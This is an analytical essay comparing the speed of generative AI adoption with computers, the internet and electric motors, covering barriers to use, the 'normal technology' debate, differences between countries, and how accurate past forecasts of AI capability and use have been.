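Outside work, 34% used AI, compared with 5% who used a computer at home. Counting use anywhere, 39.6% used AI, while computers after three years and the internet after two were each used by about 20%. Bick and colleagues think cost is a likely reason. A computer was expensive, and the internet required a modem and a subscription, but anyone with a connected device could use a chatbot for free. They had no separate figures for internet use at work.

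An October 2025 revision of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* raised the estimate of overall use in late 2024 to 45% and still described adoption at work as "as fast as" the computer's. The journal version describes it as "faster than" the computer's. The underlying pattern had hardly changed, but the two adoption curves are so close that small revisions can change the conclusion.

### Moving the starting date

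Three popular personal computers had gone on sale in 1977, four years before the IBM PC. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that counting from 1977 would make the computer's spread look slower, but they chose 1981 because the IBM PC was the first to sell more than a million units. They also report that they based their dates partly on ChatGPT's answers about when each technology reached the mass market.

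Esposito and Zhang instead count from what they call the first usable product. They date it to 1977 for computers, 1995 for the internet and February 2019 for generative AI, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model. The table gives the time each technology took to reach a similar share of American workers, which was 46% for computers in 1993, 42% for the internet in 2001 and 45% for AI in the second quarter of 2026. The internet's date of invention comes from Fink and colleagues, and the other breakthrough dates come from Esposito and Zhang.

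| Clock starts at | Computer | Internet | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough or invention | 22 years (1971) | 18 years (1983) | 13.5 years (2012) |
| First usable product | 16 years (1977) | 6 years (1995) | 7 years (2019) |
| First mass-market product | 12 years (1981) | 6 years (1995) | 3.5 years (2022) |

AI spread faster than the computer in every row, by a factor of 1.6 to 3.4. It spread slightly slower than the internet when measured from the first usable product, but nearly twice as fast when measured from the first mass-market one. GPT-2 is a doubtful choice for the first usable AI product, since it was a research model that few people without programming skills could have used, whereas a shopper in 1977 could take home a working computer. A later starting date for AI would put it level with the internet or ahead of it.

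We can avoid relying on starting dates by comparing how long each technology took to climb between the same two levels of use. AI use at work went from 33.3% to 45.2% in under two years. Computers took about five years to make the same climb, from roughly 1987 to 1992, if we draw straight lines between the survey years. The internet was faster than either, rising from 26% of workers in 2000 to 42% in 2001, although the government added a new internet question in 2001 that may explain some of the jump. In 2003 the figure was still 42%, while a forecaster extending the growth from 2000 to 2001 would have expected 74%.

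All of these are adoption rates, whereas the electric-motor figures measure intensity, the share of power that motors supplied. Esposito and Zhang date the start of electricity to the Niagara Falls transmission line of 1896. They note that motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years later, and that about 24% of American firms now use AI. The share of work hours that AI assists is a fairer comparison with the motor figure, and it was 6.3% in mid-2026, seven years after GPT-2. An hour with some help from a chatbot is hard to equate with a unit of motor power, but on this comparison AI is not clearly ahead of electric motors, which are known for having spread slowly.

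### What the past cases leave out

Comin and Hobijn's successors at WIPO chose major technologies that rich and poor countries had both widely adopted. Failures never enter the sample. The 41-year average therefore describes how long a technology took to arrive, given that it succeeded, and a forecaster also needs the chance of success:

P(spreads by a given date) = P(ever spreads) × P(spreads by that date, if it ever does)

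If half of comparable inventions ever caught on, and 60% of those did so within ten years, the chance that a new one catches on within ten years is 30%. Someone who looked only at the successes would estimate 60%. For chatbots at work, the chance of catching on at all no longer matters much, because millions of people already use them. For a specific application that has yet to find regular users, such as a system that diagnoses patients without a doctor, that chance may matter more than the speed of adoption.

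Comparing AI only with general-purpose technologies makes this worse, because wide use is part of the definition. The label is also used loosely. David and Wright complain that published lists include lasers, waterwheels and the factory system, and doubt that history has been long enough for so many separate revolutions. A forecaster choosing from such a list can find a precedent for almost any speed of adoption.

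Comparisons with earlier technologies are safer when the cases are chosen by what has to happen before people can use the technology. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* describes several cases in which the delay came early. Genetically modified crops take 16.5 years on average to get from discovery to regulatory approval. Once farmers could plant modified cotton, it covered 80% of the cropland in about ten years in the United States and five in South Africa. Clean energy technologies have typically needed decades to win even 1% of their market. Nuclear power in France reached that share within 20 years, while a cleaner way of making iron took 60. Which of these conditions apply to AI depends on the use, and the conditions for a chatbot differ from those for a driverless lorry.

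### Matching the base rate to the question

| Question | Closest precedent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| When will a country have its first users? | Adoption lags of digital technologies | 2 to 14 years on average |
| When will about half of workers use it at all? | Computers and the internet at work | Computers reached 46% in 12 to 16 years from launch; the internet reached 42% in 6, then paused |
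| When will it carry much of the work? | Motors' share of factory power | 25% after 26 years and 53% after 36, counted from first factory use |
| When will productivity statistics show it? | Rebuilt factories | A surge in the 1920s, about 40 years after first factory use |
| When will a product that needs approval spread? | Modified cotton | Many years to approval, then 5 to 10 to cover most cropland |

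A school or ministry deciding when to train its staff should use the second row. If it used the 41-year average, it would expect decades of warning and then find that its staff were already using the tools. A finance ministry forecasting tax revenue from higher productivity needs the third and fourth rows. Someone worried about misuse by a small group needs the short lags in the first row.

A government can also look at its own country's record with earlier technologies. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) compared about 115 technologies and found that countries rank in much the same order of adoption from one technology to the next. If a country adopted computers late and used them little, its government has some reason to expect the same with AI, unless whatever held the country back has changed.

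The ranges in the table understate the uncertainty, because the estimate for workers is based on only two technologies and the estimates for intensity and productivity are based on one country's factories. Instead of planning on a single date, an institution would do better to plan on an early date and a late one, perhaps using the internet's pace for the early date and the computer's for the late one, and check each year which pace its own staff are following.

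## What makes AI spread faster or slower than earlier technologies

How fast a technology spreads depends heavily on what people must do before it is worth using. AI spares them some of that work but not all of it, and how much it spares them varies from one use to another. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* includes a simple model of the choice. A worker uses generative AI for a task when

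g > m + w + e

Here g is the productivity gain from using AI for the task, and the other terms measure barriers in the same units. The term m covers barriers for everyone who does the task, such as a ban on typing patient records into a chatbot. The term w covers barriers specific to the worker, who may have little experience with AI or little reason to get more done. The last term, e, covers whatever makes AI harder for a particular worker to use on a particular task. The adoption rate for the task is the share of workers whose barriers add up to less than g.

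Suppose AI saves 25 minutes a week on a task, and workers' barriers to using it are spread evenly between the equivalent of 0 and 50 minutes. The half whose barriers are below 25 minutes will use it. If the employer then requires a 15-minute check of the output, everyone's barrier rises by 15 minutes and only a fifth will use it. A better model that saves 35 minutes raises the share to two-fifths, still below the original half. A large improvement in AI's capabilities may therefore not offset a fairly modest rule.

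### What speeds AI up

A chatbot runs on its provider's servers and reaches people through phones and laptops they already own, so trying it takes only a few minutes. ChatGPT reached about 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), call the popular chart of this growth misleading because it compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until friends join, and with Spotify, which was invitation-only at first. ChatGPT then took roughly another year to grow from 100 million to 200 million users. Delivery over existing devices let curious people try it very quickly, but this was only the first stage of diffusion.

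AI also spreads faster because people can type or speak to it in ordinary language, without specialised training. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason for AI's rapid adoption. (Anthropic makes the chatbot Claude, so it has an interest in the subject as well as unusual data.) Someone who has learned to ask for help with one task can ask for help with the next without buying or learning another program.

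The St. Louis Fed study suggests this carry-over is large. The task alone explains only 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it, but the task and the worker's identity together explain 44%. Part of that difference may arise because some people like new tools, so the researchers predicted how much each worker used AI for other tasks from the share of other workers who used it for those tasks. Among workers in the same broad occupation, a ten-point rise in the share of a worker's other tasks done with AI raised the chance of using it for a given task by about 5.5 points. This estimate assumes enthusiasts do not move towards AI-friendly tasks within their occupation, which they may well do. If the estimate is roughly right, adoption will keep deepening as people gain experience, even if the models stop improving.

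AI companies can also improve a product after people have started using it. When Anthropic added web search to Claude in March 2025, nobody had to install anything. Appel and colleagues found that the share of conversations that involved searching electronic sources had risen from 0.03% to 0.49% by August. The share in which users handed over a whole task with little back-and-forth rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months, although new kinds of users may account for some of that increase.

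An upgrade spreads much more slowly if users have to choose it. OpenAI offered ChatGPT users "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, but almost a year later fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Their use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began switching to them automatically, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Forecasters should therefore ask whether the provider will turn a new capability on by default.

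AI may also make itself easier to adopt. Firms need training materials, new procedures and code to connect a model to their databases, and AI can draft all three. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that AI might take on the role skilled workers had in working out how to use earlier technologies. In their data, the share of tasks that involved creating new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6%, while the share for fixing errors fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, reports that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has written about 90% of its own code.

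These figures show that AI writes a lot of software, but not that firms adopt AI sooner as a result. OpenAI still sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models. Of all the accelerators, AI's ability to write software has the weakest evidence, although it could become the most important.

Falling prices let providers offer free versions and build AI into cheap products. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or by a factor of about 19 a year. (A token is a chunk of text, on average a little shorter than a word.) *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, by the research group Epoch AI (2025), found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to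 900 a year, depending on the task and the level of performance. The price of matching GPT-4 on graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of about 40 a year, halving roughly every ten weeks. Both estimates stop in early 2025 or before, and Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

These prices are for a fixed level of performance, but many businesses want the best available model. Appel and colleagues found that among firms that connect their own software directly to Claude, the most common tasks cost more than the rarer ones. Capability seemed to matter more to these customers than price. However, they were early adopters, and a small business or a school may be much more sensitive to price.

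### How a capability reaches more actors

Access to a capability spreads separately from its adoption, and open-weight models usually spread access fastest. The open-weight lag is the time between when a closed model first reaches a level of performance and when an open-weight model matches it. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities was at most a few months, but they gave no measurement.

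The true lag could be longer than three months. Developers can tune a model to do well on known benchmarks without making it equally good at other tasks. A company may also use its strongest model internally before anyone outside can test it, and the estimate leaves out that period.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running it takes a lot of memory:

memory in gigabytes ≈ parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8

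A model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Running it requires a server with several data-centre chips, which most individuals could not afford to buy but many organisations could rent by the hour. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes, enough for somewhat fewer than 64 billion parameters at 4 bits each, because the model also needs working memory. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models that fit on one such card matched the best models of any size from six to twelve months earlier.

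The same AI capability may become available on the day of release to a company's customers, a few months later to groups that can rent a server, and after about a year to anyone with a good gaming computer.

### What slows AI down

If errors could do serious harm, an organisation has to find out how often AI makes them before relying on it, and laboratory tests may not reveal that. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Epic, which sells record systems to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had made.

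Liability makes errors more serious for the particular person held responsible for them. A doctor who signs a prescription drafted by AI is still responsible for it and has to check it, which can use up much of the time saved. Privacy rules can stop a worker before they even start using AI if they forbid entering the relevant data. Both raise m, the barrier that everyone doing the task faces, so training staff does little to overcome them.

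Old computer systems slow the spread of AI when it has to act on an organisation's records. A clerk can paste a letter into a chatbot, but software that settles insurance claims needs access to policies, payments and correspondence, often held in separate databases. Appel and colleagues found that complex tasks depend on giving the model the right background information, and they suggest that some firms will need costly work on their data first. Organisations can put off such work for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their guide that air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising have become obvious.

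Reorganisation takes longer still, for much the same reasons as in electrified factories. Much of an organisation's knowledge is in its employees' heads, so a model cannot learn it from documents, and each organisation may have to discover separately what works. The St. Louis Fed study offers some indirect evidence that reorganisation is slow. The share of workers who use generative AI has risen since November 2024, but the average time each user spends on it at work has stayed flat. That could mean that people are fitting AI into existing jobs while few employers are redesigning jobs around it, or that experienced users are doing more while new, lighter users pull the average down.

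Computing capacity limits how much people can use AI more than how many can try it. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had built an operating system. The run used 2.6 billion tokens and cost $917, according to Kapoor, Narayanan and several colleagues in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. That is enough tokens for about five million chatbot answers of 500 tokens each. If agents take over much more work, demand for computing could grow far faster than the number of users, and providers would have to build more data centres, raise prices or ration access. More efficient models would offset some of that growth.

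### Predicted and actual use

If capability were the main limit on AI's spread, people would use it most for the tasks it does best. Researchers have tried to predict those tasks with exposure scores. In the best-known version, Eloundou and colleagues judged, for each task, whether a language model could at least double a worker's productivity. Their broadest score assumes that developers will build useful software around the model.

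The St. Louis Fed study compared such scores with what workers reported in four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026. Workers saw the ten most important tasks of their occupation and reported which ones they did and which ones AI regularly helped with. The broadest score explained 50% of the variation in adoption between occupations and 44% between tasks. A score from 2018, designed for an earlier kind of machine learning, explained less than 1% of the variation between occupations.

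The economists then fitted a line through the exposure scores and adoption rates. The "predicted" rates below are points on that line. Each is the rate that would be typical for an occupation with that score, not a forecast.

| Occupation | Predicted use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61.0% | 16.8% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54.0% | 7.6% |
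| Bank tellers | 51.8% | 18.1% |
| Customer service representatives | 61.0% | 30.1% |
| Computer and office machine repairers | 36.0% | 75.7% |
| Special education teachers | 38.6% | 70.9% |
| Construction equipment operators | 19.5% | 60.7% |
| Chief executives | 52.4% | 79.7% |

Only about one in six medical secretaries uses AI, even though they handle text all day and language models are good at that. Much of the text is confidential, and secretaries often have to follow set procedures. A computer repairer can describe a fault to a chatbot without asking anyone, try the suggestion and see at once whether it worked. The economists suggest that autonomy explains much of the pattern, along with privacy, compliance rules and technical skill, but they did not measure any of these directly, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

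The data for individual tasks mostly support them. Only 4.9% of workers who prescribe treatments use AI for it, where the score predicts 25.5%. Among workers who check documents for accuracy or compliance, 7.9% use AI for it, against a prediction of 27.6%. But 50.1% of people who research laws and precedents use AI for it, against a prediction of 27.8%, although a mistake there can be expensive too. One difference may be that a lawyer can look up a cited case before relying on it, while a wrong prescription may not be noticed until it has harmed someone.

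The most extreme gaps are probably exaggerated. The economists included occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and with so few, the true figure behind a reported 50% could easily be 30% or 70%. The occupations with the largest gaps therefore tend to be those where chance widened the gap most, which may be why laundry workers (49.0% against 20.6%) appear near the top of the list. The exposure scores also date from GPT-4, and newer models produce noticeably different ones. Still, chance is unlikely to explain why so many clerical occupations fall well below the line.

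An institution that relied on exposure scores would overestimate AI use in its back office and underestimate it among staff who work independently. Even perfect scores for each occupation would be poor predictors of which individuals use AI, because occupation explains less than a fifth of the variation in AI use between workers.

### The argument that consequential uses take decades

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's transformative economic and social effects will take decades. They describe this timeline as their median expectation but give no probabilities. They call AI a "normal" technology, but they also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean unimportant.

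*AI as Normal Technology* argues that there is a speed limit at each stage between the invention of a method and the adaptation of organisations and laws to it. In a World Bank presentation of the same name, Narayanan illustrates the stages with programming. The language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Early adoption is individuals making simple apps with the editor, and adaptation would be a world of extreme personalisation.

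Turning a method into a product is slow when mistakes can cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but developers of driverless cars could extend their trials only as fast as safety allowed. In the meantime, a system may be able to do a task but not reliably enough to be used, which Narayanan and Kapoor call a capability–reliability gap. High scores on the bar exam, for example, are weak evidence that a model can practise law, because the exam tests memorised knowledge more than judgement.

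The later steps are slow because people and organisations have to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. Regulation slows consequential uses further, and the authors think it should. They also argue that even an arbitrarily fast first step would not matter much, because benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when researchers develop it.

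The evidence from 2026 best supports this account at the stage where organisations adapt. By mid-2026, AI assisted 6.3% of American work hours, which is well above that range but still a small share after more than three years of chatbots. No detailed task in the St. Louis Fed data had an adoption rate above 70%, and only 2.8% of tasks had a rate above 50%. The evidence on first use points the other way, since 62% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI at work or elsewhere in May 2026.

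The measure of hours is weak because it counts only work that a person does with AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that surveys of this kind miss businesses that connect AI to their systems. Appel and colleagues found that Claude completed a task with little human involvement in 77% of such business use, compared with about half of use through the chatbot. As this kind of use grows, surveys of workers will increasingly understate how intensively AI is used.

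### Whether agents can remove the bottlenecks

Critics reply that people had to reorganise work around past technologies, while a capable enough AI could do the reorganising itself. *Lab vs. Life*, an outline of the argument that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, suggests that AI might adapt to a job, whereas employers had to restructure jobs to suit earlier technologies. For instance, an AI agent could learn to use a hospital's old records system through its screens, so the hospital would not have to pay to replace it.

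The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and its capabilities then grow explosively. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that slow feedback from the real world limits only systems that learn inefficiently. Some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so driving itself does not require two decades of trials. The group also expects AI companies to adopt AI fastest, because they are expert users and face little regulation.

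Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that many bottlenecks lie outside the AI system. A better model does not shorten a clinical trial or change who is liable for a mistake. Earlier software has already sped up much of the work that AI now does, so the remaining delays tend to come from regulation and other external constraints. They therefore doubt that even AI capable of improving its own design would transform the economy quickly. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does improve itself in this way.

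Google's operating system, which AI agents built from scratch, is evidence of how much agents can speed up turning a capability into a product. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues pointed out that the "single prompt" behind it was many thousands of lines long, that Google released neither the code nor the logs, and that student-built operating systems are easy to find online. But they accepted that the project added to mounting evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. So agents can take over much of the work of building software. The project is little evidence of whether they can also get a hospital to change its procedures, because nobody's existing work depended on the new operating system.

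The two camps set out their shared views in a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both sides expected AI to spread fairly gradually until then, and agreed that strong AGI within a decade would mean the normal-technology view had failed. The three signatories from the *AI 2027* side gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Their dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor is therefore mainly about when strong AGI will arrive, and whether anyone can build it in a laboratory without years of feedback from real use.

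One of the statement's shared forecasts has already proved too cautious. The statement predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that by mid-2026 an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits should apply least in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof without waiting for anyone to adopt it. The result shows that both camps underestimated AI's capability, but it is weak evidence about how fast AI will spread through hospitals or courts.

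A more direct test would be whether an AI assistant can handle everyday errands. According to a commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, Narayanan has admitted that a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his evaluation. According to the joint statement, none of its authors would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

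### Use that bypasses institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of slow diffusion are mostly tools that an institution has to buy. They reviewed about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project replies that they consider only the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones will determine the speed. A doctor can ask for a second opinion by typing a treatment plan into a chatbot, without the meetings, contract, technicians and training that a hospital needs to adopt a sepsis tool.

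A hospital may have to deal with AI's effects on diagnosis and treatment without having adopted any AI, because doctors and patients can use it on their own. To show that professionals were already doing this, the AI Futures Project cited two studies from about 2024. In one, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In the other, AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Some patients were also already recommending AI to each other online as a way to skip the doctor.

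Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most tasks are mundane even in high-risk professions. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but its definition of use included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a sensible use because even an unreliable system can help catch errors. Malpractice liability and professional codes also discourage doctors from handing decisions over to AI.

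The 2026 task data partly support this answer. Only 4.2% of workers who evaluate patients' conditions or treatments regularly used AI for that task, and 14.3% of those who order medical tests regularly used it for theirs. These figures cover nurses and other workers as well as doctors, and they exclude occasional use, so they do not refute the 76%. But they suggest that the share of doctors who use AI is a poor measure of how often it influences a diagnosis. Hospitals still need guidance on using AI, because even 4% of such workers across a health system would affect many patients.

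Competition could also spread AI through institutions that would rather wait. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that start-ups or lightly regulated countries might adopt it boldly and outcompete the rest, much as Uber disregarded taxi laws. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition is intense in fields such as law and scientific research, but expect much of the gain to go into an arms race. For example, each side in a lawsuit may have to use AI to file longer briefs because the other does, leaving neither better off. AI would then spread quickly but barely raise measured productivity.

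Kapoor and Narayanan's argument for slow diffusion does not extend to misuse. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They rely instead on other obstacles, such as the materials, equipment and practical know-how that a biological attack would still require, and on better defences, such as using AI to find weaknesses in one's own software. But they expect schools, hospitals and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted hacking. A hospital that is slow to adopt AI for defence could therefore be more exposed than one that adopts it quickly.

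### Differences between countries

In the leading countries, more than half of working-age people use AI, while in many poorer ones fewer than 10% do. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) put the rate for the second half of 2025 at 64% in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, came 24th at 28%. Microsoft estimates these rates from activity on its own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access, and its estimates can differ widely from survey results. In May 2026, 62% of Americans reported using generative AI, more than double Microsoft's figure, and a few months of growth cannot explain the gap. Microsoft's ranking of countries is probably more reliable than its estimate for any one country, because it uses the same method everywhere.

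Appel and colleagues calculated a different measure from a million Claude conversations:

usage index = country's share of Claude use / country's share of working-age population

On an index of Claude use, a country whose people used Claude at the average rate would score 1. Israel scored 7 and Singapore 4.6, while Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. The index counts conversations, so a few heavy users can raise a country's score, and a score of 7 does not mean that seven times as many people use AI. The index also covers only Claude, which may be more popular in some countries than in others.

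Use of Claude rises strongly with national income, as one would expect if the main things that speed AI's spread depend on what richer countries already have. Delivery over existing devices helps only people who own a device and can afford a connection, and a free chatbot is less useful to someone whose work involves little text. Coding also makes up a larger share of Claude use in India, more than half compared with about a third worldwide, which suggests that programmers came first and other occupations have yet to follow.

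Rates per head are the right figures for a ministry planning to train its workforce, but they can hide large numbers of users. India's use per head is about a quarter of the average, yet it accounts for 7.2% of all Claude use, second to the United States at 21.6%.

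## How accurate forecasts of AI progress and adoption have been

By late 2026, enough forecasts had come due to check how well people had weighed what speeds AI up against what slows it down. Forecasts of capability and adoption need separate scores, because a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the other. So far, most forecasters have expected new capabilities to arrive later than they did. The record on adoption is shorter, with some forecasts too high and others too low.

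### Forecasts of capability

Between June and October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They included experts in those fields and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer, and the organisers scored the forecasts on those questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

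Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what actually happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
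| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same general improvement in language models led to all four outcomes, so they were closer to one large surprise than four separate ones. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a 1-in-32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures a 1-in-500 chance.

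The tournament's participants underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. So a general tendency to underestimate technology cannot explain the errors about AI.

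In all six cases the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore come as much from a habit of expecting progress as from knowledge of the subject. Another difference is that the AI questions were about what a system could do in a test, while the carbon question was about how much equipment companies had built and run. Two climate questions are too few to show that people generally overestimate deployment, but the results are consistent with that.

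Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, though there was still no evidence that it beat extending the current trend.

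The simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that never happened, or quantities that change slowly. Their success does not mean that extending a trend line would have predicted the Olympiad gold, and someone in 2022 who assumed no change would have given it no chance.

An earlier contest produced similar errors. From 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on benchmarks, including MATH. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the superforecasters who took part underestimated progress the most. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the best calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities came closest to how often the predicted outcomes occurred. By the second year, the forecasts of machine-learning researchers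 had improved, but those of the superforecasters were still too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel to track such forecasts. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). They have answered regular surveys since June 2025, alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

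Some of the panel's forecasts were outdated within weeks. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them. Five years of expected progress therefore amounted to only a few problems, so the result is weaker than the percentages suggest.

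In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the panel forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the testing group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also shows that superforecasters had become less cautious. Their median date for eight-hour tasks was 2028, two years before the experts'.

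### The Riemann hypothesis

In August and September 2025 the panel considered much harder mathematics, forecasting whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each, and mathematicians had since solved only one. The survey report, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), gives the experts' median probabilities as 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040.

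On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof came 14 months after the survey closed and 13 months before the end of 2027, the earliest of the panel's three dates. The 10% for 2027 is therefore as relevant as the 20% for 2030.

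The answer to the panel's question is "yes" only if the Clay Institute reports that someone has found a solution. Unless AI found it alone, a majority of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably could not have made it without AI. A formal answer may therefore come well after the proof.

Murphy and colleagues score such forecasts with the Brier score:

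B = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If the question resolves as "yes", the panel's medians will score 0.81 for 2027, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040. The first two scores are poor, but all three depend on the same event, so they should not count as separate errors.

A single outcome can shift confidence in a forecaster without settling whether the forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose an observer had thought it equally likely that the right probability of a proof by the end of 2027 was 10% or 50%. A proof was five times as likely under 50%, so the observer should now favour 50% by five to one. But a well-calibrated forecaster who gives 10% to each of ten events should expect about one to happen. The panel has answered dozens of questions, and the surprising results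 attract the most attention. The case that its experts underestimated AI's capabilities is stronger because the programming and task-length forecasts erred in the same direction.

The experts' forecasts also varied widely around the median. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a group of 17 forecasters gave a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030, but under stricter criteria: AI had to work independently, and a peer-reviewed journal had to publish the result.

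Many of the panel's sceptics pointed to the base rate. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 0.04 a year, and at a constant rate the chance of at least one more within t years is

P = 1 − exp(−0.04t)

Based on the historical record, the chance of a solution is 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030, almost exactly the panel's medians. The match may be a coincidence, since panelists gave many different reasons. Still, they thought a solution that relied on AI was about as likely as the historical record suggests for a solution of any kind. That record came from mathematicians working without capable AI, so it was a poor basis for forecasting what capable AI would add.

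The proof is strong evidence of what AI can do in mathematics, but not of how many mathematicians use it, let alone how many accountants do.

### Forecasts of use

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster compared AI to a battery because its capabilities build up quickly but people put them to use more slowly. He was explaining a low forecast for driverless taxis, which need approval city by city. For office work, the best available test of this idea is the share of American work hours assisted by generative AI, which economists estimate from workers' own reports.

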